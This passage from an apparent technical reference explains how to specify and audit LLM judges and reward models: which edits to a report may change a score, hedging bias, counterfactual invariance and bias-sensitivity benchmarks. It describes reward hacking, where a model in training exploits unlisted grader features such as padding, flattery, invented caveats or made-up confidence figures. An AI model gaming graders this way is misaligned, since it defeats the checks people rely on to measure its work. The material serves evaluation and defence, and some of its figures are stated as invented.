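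Models also have trouble when someone gives them the numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models use a fixed set of phrases to describe simulated predictions about floods, cancer and other events. Some phrases described how likely an event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and others described how certain the prediction itself was. For example, a 75% chance of flooding is a firmer prediction if it rests on 950 observations than on 50.

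The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again. But their phrases did not reliably match the numbers, and they did worse at describing certainty than likelihood. Giving them the key statistics, instead of having them work these out from samples, did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, though one was GPT-5.4. A figure with its basis ("75%, from 50 observations") therefore deserves more credit from a grader than "fairly likely", because readers can interpret it in the same way and someone can later check it.

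### When a caveat earns credit

A merit grader should credit a caveat only if it is true, specific and relevant. The team's records can show whether it is true. It is specific if it describes this study and wouldn't apply equally well to most others. It is relevant if it would change what a sensible reader believes or does. The table applies these tests to sentences the team might add to its report for the product manager.

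| Caveat | True | Specific | Relevant | Effect on merit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We ran each method once per dataset, so chance may explain part of the gap." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Credit |
| "Further research is needed." | Yes | No | No | None |
| "Comparing methods is a complex and nuanced matter." | Too vague to check | No | No | None |
| "We did not test either method on medieval Latin." | Yes | Yes | No | None |
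| "We tested the methods only on emails." | No | Yes | Yes | Deduction |

Credit for caveats must not make a weak study look better than a strong one. Suppose another team runs each method five times per dataset. It has no single runs to confess, so a grader that gave a bonus for each good caveat might score its report lower. The better study should still come out ahead:

1. Five runs per dataset, accurately reported: 8 points.
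2. One run per dataset, with the limit stated: 6 points.
3. One run per dataset, with the limit left out: 5 points.
4. One run per dataset, with the claim that method A "decisively outperforms" method B: 3 points.

These scores are invented, but a grader can produce this order by making its own list of important limits from the team's records and deducting points for any that the report omits. Extra caveats then earn no points, and a team isn't penalized for having few limits to report. This method depends on complete records, because a grader can't confirm from the report alone how many times the team ran the tests.

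A reader-benefit score should also consider the placement and number of caveats. The manager needs to read about the single runs next to the 2.1-point lead, not as item 14 in a list of 20 true limits. When the score is used as a training signal, a caveat the grader can't check should not raise it, because a model can invent caveats as easily as it can add headings. The grader also shouldn't penalise every hedge as wasted words, because length penalties in training can make models overconfident.

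### Who loses when graders penalise hedging

People can also hedge out of politeness. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) prepared two answers to each of 100 job-interview questions. Both were meant to have the same content, but one used phrases such as "I think" and "it seems" and the other stated everything directly. Seven language models scored the answers on a five-point scale in simulated ten-question interviews, then decided whether the candidate should advance.

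Hedged answers averaged 2.610 points, about 20% lower than the 3.276 for direct answers. (The abstract gives 25.6%, which is close to the gap as a share of the hedged score.) Every model scored direct answers higher, and candidates who hedged were more likely to face rejection or reservations.

The models' explanations often gave a reason other than tone. In a sample of these explanations, missing detail came up for 60 of 66 interviews with hedged answers and 53 of 66 with direct ones. The researchers take the similar rates as a sign that the content was equally detailed. The small difference might also mean that hedging made the same details seem thinner. If so, an employer who read only the explanation would not learn that tone had affected the result.

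"I think an index would speed up the query" is literally a slightly weaker claim than "an index would speed up the query," so it isn't obvious that the two deserve the same score. But the researchers chose hedges that would not suggest a lack of knowledge, and they cite evidence that some people hedge more than others even when they are equally confident and expert. For those people, "I think" is a habit of speech, and a grader that treats it as doubt will underrate what they know.

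A grader that penalizes hedging could disadvantage women, among other groups. In a study of job interviews that Kharchenko and colleagues cite, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32. That difference is small compared with the one in the experiment, which compared deliberately hedged answers with answers that had no hedges. The average gap between women's and men's scores is therefore likely to be much smaller than 20%, although it could still affect decisions near a cutoff. The penalty would be largest for individuals who hedge a lot, whatever their sex.

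Employers also lose if they reject a competent candidate for being polite, or hire one whose confident manner hides real gaps in knowledge. An auditor can check for this by deleting phrases like "I think" where they only soften the tone and seeing whether the score changes. The auditor should keep "I have never used this database in production" because it describes the candidate's experience.

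## Writing down which edits may change the score

Two auditors could apply the rulings on layout, framing and caveats differently. A specifier can make the rulings precise by listing edits and stating how each may change the score, if at all. The specifier only needs to know whether two versions of a report deserve the same score and, if not, which deserves more, even if the right score for either is unknown.

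Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the computer scientist Tsong Yueh Chen and explains that it helps when the correct output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. For example, a tester may not know whether a program has labelled the mood of a sentence correctly, but can still check that swapping a word for a synonym doesn't change the label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied the idea to language models with invariance tests, where the output must stay the same after an edit, and directional expectation tests, where it must change in a stated way.

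### Invariance sets

Let $x$ be a piece of work, $g(x)$ the grader's average score for it over repeated gradings, and $t$ an edit that turns $x$ into a new version, $t(x)$. An invariance set $T$ is a list of edits that must leave the score unchanged, apart from noise:

$$-\tau \le g(t(x)) - g(x) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } t \in T \text{ and every } x \text{ to which } t \text{ applies}$$

If the plain report on methods A and B scores 6.0 and the tolerance $\tau$ is 0.2, every edit on the list must produce a version that scores between 5.8 and 6.2. The tolerance allows for the noise that remains after averaging and should be smaller than any difference that would change a decision.

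Each edit needs a stated condition for when it applies. For example, moving a paragraph is harmless only if phrases like "this gap" still refer to the same thing afterwards. Published lists don't always meet such conditions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes reWordBench, a test set with 28 supposedly meaning-preserving changes. Some of them always preserve meaning, but others, such as converting text to speech and back, may not.

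The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is harmless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that changing a word or two, such as "some" to "all", can alter a claim, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it intact.

### Counterfactual invariance

An auditor who has only an archive of reports and their scores can't compare two versions of the same report, because each team wrote only one. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out what such an auditor can check instead. They call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to a feature $Z$ if

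$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'$$

where $X(z)$ is the text that would have existed if the feature had had the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. If $Z$ is polish, the grader must give a report the score it would have given had the same team written it without polish.

No archive contains both texts, but a counterfactually invariant grader's scores must still show certain statistical patterns on ordinary data. The expected pattern depends on why the feature and the quality are correlated.

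Suppose, as before, that 80 of 100 strong reports are polished but only 40 of 100 weak ones are, because careful teams do stronger research and also polish more. A grader that judges merit perfectly and ignores polish gives every strong report 8 and every weak one 4. Polished reports then average 6.67 and plain ones 5.0, although polish had no influence on any score. An auditor who required equal averages would wrongly fail this grader. The right check is to compare polished and plain reports of the same quality, which here get equal scores.

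Now suppose that "quality" means readers' votes, and that the reports come from two websites, each with 100 strong and 100 weak reports. One site has generous voters and a template that adds headings to every report. The other has strict voters and no headings. On the generous site, 90 strong and 60 weak reports get a positive vote. On the strict site, 60 strong and 10 weak reports do. A perfect grader's scores average 6.0 on both sites, so comparing the two averages is the right check here. But among reports with a positive vote, those with headings average 6.4 and those without average 7.4, so comparing reports with the same vote would make the perfect grader look biased against headings.

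| How polish and quality came to be correlated | What a grader that ignores polish must show |
|---|---|
| The quality of the research shapes the report, and careful teams also polish more | Equal scores for polished and plain reports of the same quality |
| Readers' votes define quality, and something else, such as the website, affects both votes and polish | Equal scores for polished and plain reports overall |
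| Readers' votes define quality, and the archive left out some combinations, such as plain reports with bad votes | Equal scores for polished and plain reports with the same vote, provided that polish affects nothing else that readers vote on |

Developers can also train a model to show one of these patterns by penalising departures from it, but choosing the wrong pattern can make the problem worse. Veitch and colleagues trained models to tell from a product review whether the product was clothing, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews, which should have made no difference. The models became more sensitive to the swap when training penalised overall differences between favourable and unfavourable reviews, and less sensitive when it penalised differences within each product category, which matched how the data arose.

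In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried both penalties on reward models, and neither was always better. In one test, the training data linked correct answers with the opening "Yes, you are right." A model trained with an ordinary reward model still used that opening on 93% of test prompts, compared with 63% when the reward model had the overall penalty and 20% when it had the penalty within preferred and rejected answers. But on film reviews, the overall penalty raised accuracy to about 88%, while the other penalty lowered it below the ordinary model's.

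Even the right pattern doesn't prove that a grader ignores the feature. If a grader adds a point for headings in half of all reports and deducts one in the other half, the average score is the same with or without headings, but every report with headings gets the wrong score. Editing reports directly is therefore the better check when an auditor can do it.

They also avoid a demand that is too strong for grading. Veitch and colleagues note that enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. Similarly, a team that likes tables might notice the loss on phone transcripts while making one, and report it. If the team had disliked tables, that result might be missing. A grader counterfactually invariant to the team's liking for tables would therefore have to ignore the phone result as well. But an edit that puts existing figures into a table changes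 only the layout.

### Why invariance is too weak

A grader can do well on invariance by giving nearly everything the same score, as the paper-reviewing model OpenReviewer did. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that auditors must also check whether scores change when they should.

Researchers tested seven LLM judges on edited scientific sentences. Some edits changed only the formatting, register or order of clauses. Others made the claim exceed its evidence, for example by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins. Three people decided whether each edit changed the claim, without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers then chose a cut-off for each judge so that it kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made the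 claim exceed its evidence.

The judges detected a stronger quantifier 44.5% of the time and a deleted hedge only 21% of the time. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the meaningful edits. All seven are small or inexpensive models, so stronger judges may do better.

The two figures should not be averaged. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 100% and 0%, one that changes it after every edit scores 0% and 100%, and both average 50%. Chen and colleagues' sensitivity measure also counts a change in either direction, so a judge that raised its score for an overclaim would count as sensitive. A specification should therefore state whether the score must rise or fall.

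Demanding too much invariance can do harm. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found this with image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. One classifier of handwritten digits was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change below a certain size. The researchers made changes below that size by hand until people saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of these images, because its developers had trained it to ignore changes that mattered. A rule that no edit of fewer than five words may affect the score would likewise make a grader of reports ignore edits that matter.

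### Four kinds of rule

A specification can cover both harmless and meaningful edits with four kinds of rule. The margin $m$ is the smallest change that counts as a real rise or fall. It must be larger than the tolerance, or noise alone could satisfy the rule. The examples are for a merit score.

| Rule | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Must not move | $-\tau \le g(t(x)) - g(x) \le \tau$ | Add headings |
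| Must not fall | $g(t(x)) \ge g(x) - \tau$ | Explain a step that some readers may find unclear |
| Must rise | $g(t(x)) \ge g(x) + m$ | Add the true sentence about single runs |
| Must fall | $g(t(x)) \le g(x) - m$ | Change "on three datasets" to "on all customer messages" |

The rule "must not fall" suits edits that may add value but can't remove any. Someone who wants to stop an edit from raising the score can apply the same rule to the reverse edit. For example, if deleting flattery must not lower the score, then adding flattery can't raise it.

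*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines a metamorphic relation as a property that links two or more inputs and their outputs. All four rules fit this definition, and the last three are ordering constraints. Fein and colleagues' order for hedged and flat answers consists of three such constraints in a row.

A fixed list of rules can't suit every purpose. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) offers a fixed set of tests for LLM judges, one of which requires the same score when a response becomes longer "with additional explanation". That test may suit a correctness score, but a reader-benefit score should rise if the reader needed the explanation. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) gives a similar example, in which adding a relevant detail should lower a score for concision and raise a score for coverage.

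Ludwick and Hsiao had an AI agent read each scorer's description and write rules for it. Across five scorers, including ones for faithfulness, fluency and toxicity, the agent produced 108 rules that fit their scorer's purpose, according to a panel of GPT-5.2 verdicts, compared with seven from a fixed set of tests. When the researchers applied every fixed test to every scorer, the panel judged 10 of the 35 pairings unsuitable.

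They then ranked 11 models by how often each obeyed the rules for judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. The ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with one based on human labels when they used the agent's rules, compared with 0.10 when they used the fixed set. This supports writing rules for each purpose, though the comparison covers only one purpose and used three times as many test cases for the agent's rules. The panel also rejected 25 of the agent's 133 rules, so a specifier should still read each one.

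### Checking the rules for contradictions

Chen and colleagues first listed "hedge padding" among the edits that should leave the verdict unchanged, and removing a hedge among those that should change it. No grader can satisfy both requirements, because removing a hedge just reverses adding one. The researchers therefore dropped "hedge padding", and they admit that the contradictory list "still looked fine as a list of names".

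A specifier can find such conflicts with simple arithmetic. Every rule says that one version must score at least $w$ points more than another:

- "Must rise" gives $w = m$ from the original to the edited version, and "must fall" gives $w = m$ from the edited version to the original.
- "Must not fall" gives $w = -\tau$ from the original to the edited version. "Must not move" gives $w = -\tau$ in both directions.

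The specifier follows the rules from version to version until they loop back to the start, and adds up the values of $w$ along the loop. If the total is above zero, no grader can follow all the rules, because a version would have to score higher than itself. If no loop has a total above zero, some set of scores satisfies all the rules, provided the scale is wide enough.

Suppose $\tau = 0.2$ and $m = 0.5$. Adding the sentence about single runs must raise the merit score, so $w = 0.5$. If the list also says that shortening a report by one sentence must not move the score, then deleting the new sentence leads back to the plain report with $w = -0.2$. The total is 0.3, which is above zero, so the rules conflict. The specifier has to limit the shortening rule to sentences that carry no information.

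Harmless-looking edits can also add up to a harmful one. Each sentence below looks like a light paraphrase of the one before:

1. "Method A scored 2.1 points higher than method B on average over three datasets."
2. "Method A outscored method B by an average of 2.1 points over three datasets."
3. "Method A outscored method B by an average of 2.1 points across datasets."
4. "Method A outscores method B by an average of 2.1 points."

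Sentence 4 makes a general claim that three datasets can't support, so replacing sentence 1 with sentence 4 must lower the score. If each light paraphrase may move the score by at most 0.2, the three steps give $w = -0.6$ and the way back gives 0.5. The total is −0.1, so the check passes, because the repeated tolerance hides the conflict. The tolerance would also let a writer gain two points from ten harmless edits worth 0.2 each.

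The remedy is to treat any sequence of "must not move" edits as a single edit with a single tolerance. The total is then $-0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3$, so at least one step doesn't belong on the list. Here two don't, because "across datasets" omits the number of datasets and "outscores" states a past result as a general fact.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, show how small changes can add up. They had a small Llama model translate news articles into another language and back 100 times. In one article, a lorry driver was fined after his load fell on a passing car. With Thai as the other language, the driver was still fined after two rounds, but after ten the fine had gone to a bus, and after 100 a small car had received compensation. Articles translated through French kept their facts much better. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found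 that some chains of repeated rephrasing keep drifting while others settle into a short cycle. Anyone who checks a chain of edits should therefore compare the final version with the original, because comparing each version only with the previous one can miss the drift.

### Two specifications for the report on methods A and B

The two specifications below are this reference's own proposal, based on the arguments in the preceding sections. Nobody has tested them as a set. They are written for a case where the plain report gives the figure for each dataset, including method A's loss on phone transcripts, the reader is the product manager, and both graders can see the team's records.

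| Edit | Merit score | Reader-benefit score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the main result to the top | Must not move | Must rise | The evidence is the same, but the manager finds the result sooner |
| Add three headings | Must not move | Must not fall | Headings may help slightly in a 300-word report |
| Put the figures in a table with one row per dataset | Must not move | Must rise | The manager can compare the datasets at a glance |
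| Put "Method A beat method B" in bold | Must not move | Must not move | Bold gives the manager nothing more to check |
| Change "better on two of the three datasets" to "worse on one of the three" | Must not move | Must not move | The report gives all three figures |
| Add a paragraph of padding | Must not move | Must fall | No claim changes, but the manager loses time |
| Add "We ran each method once per dataset" | Must rise | Must rise | This true limit affects how far to trust the result |
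| Add "We tested the methods only on emails" | Must fall | Must fall | The caveat is false |
| Change "on three datasets" to "on all customer messages" | Must fall | Must fall | The phone result contradicts the broader claim |
| Change "scored 2.1 points higher" to "decisively outperforms" | Must fall | Must fall | Single runs can't justify such certainty |
| Delete the phone result | Must fall | Must fall | The manager would count it against method A |
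| Add a famous professor's endorsement without evidence | Must not move | Must not move | Any writer can add a name, and it tells the manager nothing about the tests |
| Add another team's results from five runs, with the data attached | Must rise | Must rise | This is new evidence that the grader can check |
| Delete a sentence that flatters the reader | Must not move | Must not fall | Flattery contains no information about the methods |

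A "must rise" rule applies only when the score has room to rise and the report lacks the sentence or table the rule covers. The rules also need a limit on the number of headings, because without one the reader-benefit grader could never mark down a report with a heading above every sentence.

With a tolerance of 0.2 and a margin of 0.5, a merit grader would satisfy the rules if it gave the carefully limited report 6.0, the polished one 5.1, the plain one 5.0 and the inflated one 3.0. A grader that ranked the inflated report above the carefully limited one would break at least one rule.

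The table of edits doesn't yet cover a report that combines good layout with an overclaim. Suppose the plain report has a reader-benefit score of 6.0. Writing "decisively outperforms" could lower that by 0.5 points and adding a table could raise it by 0.5, so the report with both edits would tie with the honest plain one. This result would satisfy every row, even though the specifier decided earlier that form should never outweigh substance.

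The specification therefore also needs a rule that a report with an overclaim must score at least 0.5 points below the honest plain version, however good its layout is. Since a table must add at least 0.5 points, the penalty for an overclaim must be at least 1.0. If the writer also moves the result to the top, which must add another 0.5, the penalty must be at least 1.5. A specifier who finds that too harsh can reduce the credit for layout.

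### Separating form from substance

One objection is that every edit to a report's form also changes what it conveys. The order shows what the writer thinks is important, an added phrase may explain something, and even a synonym can shift the tone. If so, every "must not move" entry is mistaken.

Chen and colleagues asked annotators whether each kind of edit changed what a sentence claimed, and planned to drop any kind with less than 75% agreement. Agreement was 100% for formatting, 98% for register and 97% for reordering, but only 69% for padding and 40% for elaboration, meaning a clause that renames or restates something already in the sentence.

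Part of the problem was that the model writing the padding used phrases like "as is well known", which add claims. Three revisions of the prompt didn't stop this, but an automatic check against a list of such phrases did. In a batch of 46 length-changing edits, the share that most annotators thought had changed the claim fell from 67.4% to 10.9%. But one annotator still thought that naming a thing more precisely changed the claim, while the other two almost never did.

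The objection is therefore right about elaboration, but much weaker for layout and order. A specification needs agreement only about particular edits to a particular kind of work, not a general theory of where form ends. Where competent readers disagree about an edit, the specifier can choose "must not fall" or leave the edit out. The entry for padding is one of the weakest in the table, and should cover only passages that readers agree add nothing.

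These annotators judged single scientific sentences, and agreement may be lower for whole papers. In some kinds of writing, form and substance may be almost impossible to separate. Moving a line break can change a poem's effect, so the list of harmless edits for a poetry merit score would be very short.

### Whose taste the list records

Someone has to decide which features are irrelevant, because the mathematics doesn't determine this. Veitch and colleagues call it "a problem-specific judgement" that each analyst must make. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that the "true" causes their reward model learns are the ones its user believes to be true. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length as an example of a factor that has no effect on the true reward, but length does matter to the manager with thirty reports to read.

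Whoever writes the list may also mistake a familiar style for a neutral one. If the edits that must not change the score only turn one kind of standard English into another, a grader can mark down answers written in a dialect without breaking any rule.

Omitting the list doesn't solve this, because the grader still has unwritten preferences from its training. People can dispute a written entry. Here the specifier can add the row "Rewrite the report in a dialect that the manager reads easily", with "must not move" for both scores.

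Counterfactual invariance helps check that row, because the feature $Z$ can also be a protected attribute such as race or sex. Veitch and colleagues show that counterfactual invariance is then the same as counterfactual fairness. Requiring equal scores overall is then called demographic parity, and requiring equal scores at the same quality is called equalised odds. These two standards usually conflict. As with polish, which one follows from counterfactual fairness depends on how the attribute and the quality came to be correlated.

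The specifier can also set in advance how much the judges must agree, as Chen and colleagues did, and include judges from groups whose writing the grader might undervalue. Judges who agree may still only share a taste. And if the manager finds a dialect hard to read, being fair to the writer conflicts with helping the reader. The specifier then has to choose, and should record the reason so that others can challenge it.

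### Features that nobody has listed

A model in training may find a feature that isn't on the list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model and identified six ways a model might exploit that reward model, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and quantified uncertainty. The table above covers padding and a prestigious endorsement but has no entry for a made-up figure such as "we are 87% confident".

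Automated searches can find some of these features. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a reward-model benchmark for surface features that predict which answer counts as better. It found length and formatting without any instruction to look for them. In one part of the benchmark, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. There may have been nothing to find, or the method may have been unable to describe what was there.

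A general test for whether two versions have the same substance would be better, but a result by Tramèr and colleagues shows why nobody should expect a perfect one. They considered a distance measure that always places two items of the same class closer together than two items of different classes. Anyone with such a measure could classify a new item by finding the nearest labeled one, so building the measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Similarly, a specifier with a perfect measure of whether reports have equal merit would hardly need a grader.

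In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that a text arises from hidden factors, some relevant to its quality and some not. They prove that the relevant factors can in theory be identified from data, even without a measure of the irrelevant ones. This could help keep features that nobody listed from affecting a reward model's scores. But the guarantee depends on their assumptions about how the data arise, and hidden factors are harder for outsiders to inspect than a written list.

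The list is best treated as examples of a general rule. For a merit score, any edit that keeps every claim, piece of evidence and stated limit must leave the score unchanged, whether or not the edit is on the list. If an auditor finds a new feature that raises scores, it already counts as a fault under this rule, and the specifier adds an entry so that later audits check for it. The "must rise" and "must fall" entries also help, because a grader can't satisfy them by ignoring the work. A model can still exploit an unlisted feature until someone notices it, and a grader that passes every entry may have faults that the list doesn't cover.

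## Testing a grader against the list

To find out whether a grader follows the list, an auditor makes each edit on real reports, has the grader score the versions with and without it, and compares the change in score with the rule. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect reports from across the quality range, and have experts decide which are weak and which are strong. The grader's own first scores are a poor guide, because some of them are high or low only by chance.
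2. Make each edit in both directions, for example by adding headings to reports without them and deleting headings from reports that have them. Li and colleagues' experiment on conference papers, with a positive and a negative version for each kind of framing, is a good model.
3. Check that each edit changed only what the auditor intended. For a "must not move" rule, both versions must contain the same claims, evidence and stated limits.
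4. Have the grader score every version blind, in a fresh session with no label that shows which version is the edit. A grader that compares two versions should see each pair in both orders.
5. Within each pair, subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it, then average these differences.

Scores for strong and weak reports may differ by several points. If the auditor compared reports with headings to different reports without them, that variation could hide an effect of 0.2 points. Both reports in a pair contain the same research, so its quality doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

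The order of the versions can mislead too. When Soumik first built pairs to test for a preference for markdown, the markdown answer always came first. A judge that favoured the first answer would have seemed to favour markdown. Soumik later added a copy of each pair with the order reversed and averaged the results.

The auditor also needs to know how much the scores vary when nothing changes. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) measures this by giving judges of code the same cases again, and *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) repeats each judgment five times. *Bias in the Loop* reports that judges' scores depend heavily on the prompt, so the auditor should test with the exact prompt the grader will use in practice.

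### Traces that rewriting leaves

A short script can add headings or remove bolding without changing anything else. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses such scripts to change only spelling and punctuation, which lets anyone reproduce the edits exactly. Changing the tone or framing of a report usually takes a language model, and models tend to change other things too.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a rewrite can distort a test when it changes more than the feature being tested. The researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the opening letter affected a reward model's scores, which it shouldn't. One review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

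Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again. This third version still had no typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the opening letter made no difference. Across the whole collection, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from a single rewrite became less and less accurate.

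For a report $x$ without headings, let $R_+$ be the rewriting model's instruction to add headings and $R_-$ its instruction to remove them. The two estimates of the effect are

$$\text{one rewrite: } g(R_+(x)) - g(x) \qquad\qquad \text{RATE: } g(R_+(x)) - g(R_-(R_+(x)))$$

Suppose the plain report scores 5.0, the model's rewrite with headings scores 5.5, and a second rewrite that removes the headings scores 5.3. Comparing the plain report with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.5, but RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 0.2. The other 0.3 points came from something else the model did, such as smoothing the sentences.

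RATE is guaranteed to work only under two assumptions. First, the model's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature. If it drops a sentence whenever it removes headings but not when it adds them, the missing sentence distorts the result. Second, the unintended changes must affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present. The auditor also still has to check the content. If the model overstates a claim in the first rewrite and leaves it overstated in the second, its effect on the score cancels out, but the auditor has tested a different report from the one intended.

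When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. Some of the length bias that people attribute to reward models may therefore come from how they measured it. Adding a feature can also have a different effect from removing it, so the auditor should report the two separately. Cost is rarely an obstacle, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

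### A worked test

Suppose the rule is that adding headings must not change the merit score. The auditor first has the grader score each of 200 unaltered reports twice. The differences between the two scores average about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.6, which is the grader's noise.

The auditor then compares each report with its version with headings. If these differences are equally spread out, the standard error of their average is

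$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.042$$

The headings raise the score by 0.19 points on average. The 95% confidence interval is $0.19 \pm 1.96 \times 0.042$, or about 0.11 to 0.27. Noise mostly cancels out over 200 pairs, so the specifier can set a stricter tolerance for the average than the 0.2 points allowed for a single report. If that tolerance is 0.10, the grader fails, because the whole interval lies above it.

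A grader should pass only if the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. If the interval crosses either limit, the audit is too small to be conclusive. An audit of 200 pairs can detect a shift of 0.19, but it is too small to pass a good grader reliably. The interval extends 0.083 points on each side of the average, so the average would have to fall within 0.017 of zero. A grader that completely ignored headings would pass only about 31% of the time. To raise that to 90%, the auditor could use about 470 pairs, or keep the 200 pairs and average four gradings of each version, which halves the noise.

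### Effects that cancel out

Opposite effects can cancel out in the average. If headings add 0.4 points to weak reports and take 0.4 points from an equal number of strong ones, the average change is zero, but the gap between weak and strong reports shrinks by 0.8 points.

In Soumik's results, GPT-4o had an average markdown preference of only 0.10, on a scale from −1 (always choosing prose) to 1 (always choosing markdown). Its preference was 0.40 for factual questions, 0.35 for mathematics and for following instructions, −0.15 for coding and −0.45 for creative writing. Each topic's figure comes from only 20 comparisons, but a developer who used GPT-4o to grade stories would still be wrong to rely on the average.

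The auditor should therefore report results separately for weak and strong works and for each kind of task. The spread of the score differences can also reveal effects the auditor didn't think to separate. In the example with weak and strong reports, the standard deviation would rise from 0.6 to about 0.72, because the opposite shifts add to the noise. If the differences vary clearly more for edited pairs than for unchanged texts scored twice, the edit must be affecting some reports differently from others.

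### Graders that pass by ignoring the work

A grader that gives every report the same score would pass every "must not move" test, so the auditor should pair each of these tests with one where a real improvement must raise the score. The invented results below pair the headings test with one that adds the true sentence about single runs. Adding that sentence must raise the score by at least 0.5.

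| Grader | Change after adding headings (95% interval) | Change after adding the true limit (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) | 0.72 (0.64 to 0.80) | Fails, because it rewards headings |
| B | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) | Fails, because it barely responds to either edit |
| C | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) | 0.70 (0.62 to 0.78) | Passes both tests |

Grader B would have looked best in an audit that tested only headings. Chen and colleagues prove that a grader's steadiness under harmless edits is independent of its responsiveness to meaningful ones, so an auditor can't infer one from the other. Dev and colleagues' test set includes both layout changes that shouldn't affect the verdict and reversals of meaning that should flip it.

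Soumik paired two tests of length in this way. In 50 pairs, one answer was mostly a padded version of the other. In 25 more, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of its length. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both chose the complete answer every time. Gemini also favoured the padded version (0.40 on the same scale from −1 to 1), while Claude slightly preferred the version without padding (−0.12). The test with shortened answers is easy, however, and a judge that passes it might still overlook one missing result.

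Graders do worse on harder tests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on 493 pairs of model-written answers, where one answer met a given criterion and the other violated it. The grader judged both answers correctly in only 37.7% of pairs. It gave both the same verdict in 44.4% and got both wrong in 17.8%.

### JudgeBiasBench and the difference between bias and error

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" only for judgments that change because of features irrelevant to the task. A judge that prefers "the square root of 36 is 7" to the correct answer may just be bad at arithmetic, which the paper calls an error. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 kinds of bias. Seven concern the text itself: length, cited authorities, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. The other five concern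 the order of the answers, the writer's stated gender, the writer's stated race, a claim that most people prefer one answer, and a phrase that makes the later answer look like a considered revision.

To test for the seven textual biases, the researchers started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. A language model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. To separate bias from error, they then counted only pairs that the judge had got right before the edit:

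$$\text{bias sensitivity rate} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before the edit and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before the edit}}$$

The table shows results for three LLM judges and one reward model, none of them current. The last column can be calculated from the accuracy before the edits and the number of verdicts that changed in each direction.

| Grader | Bias sensitivity rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
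|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 69.1% | 47.6% |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 476 | 273 | 83.8% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 83.9% | 81.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The bias sensitivity rate alone exaggerates bias in the better graders. Some of their correct verdicts were lucky and could flip after any rewrite, even an irrelevant one. The Skywork model's verdicts flipped from wrong to right almost as often as from right to wrong, and chance could explain the difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts flipped from right to wrong nine times as often as the reverse, which is clear evidence of bias.

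Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't predict this weakness. Another reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, had almost the same accuracy as the Skywork model before the edits (83.1%), but its bias sensitivity rate was twice as high, at 23.3%.

The benchmark tests whether form can outweigh a difference in substance, so it can miss smaller effects of form on the score. For example, a grader could add half a point for headings without changing the winner of any pair. To check a "must not move" rule, an auditor still has to compare the scores directly.

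### When the checker shares the grader's bias

Zhou and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check whether the rewriting had accidentally made the worse answer better. They kept a pair only if this model still chose the answer that people had preferred. A filter like this is necessary. In one pair, a user wrote "I want to argue with you", and a rewrite meant only to improve the formatting turned the worse answer into a useful guide to debating.

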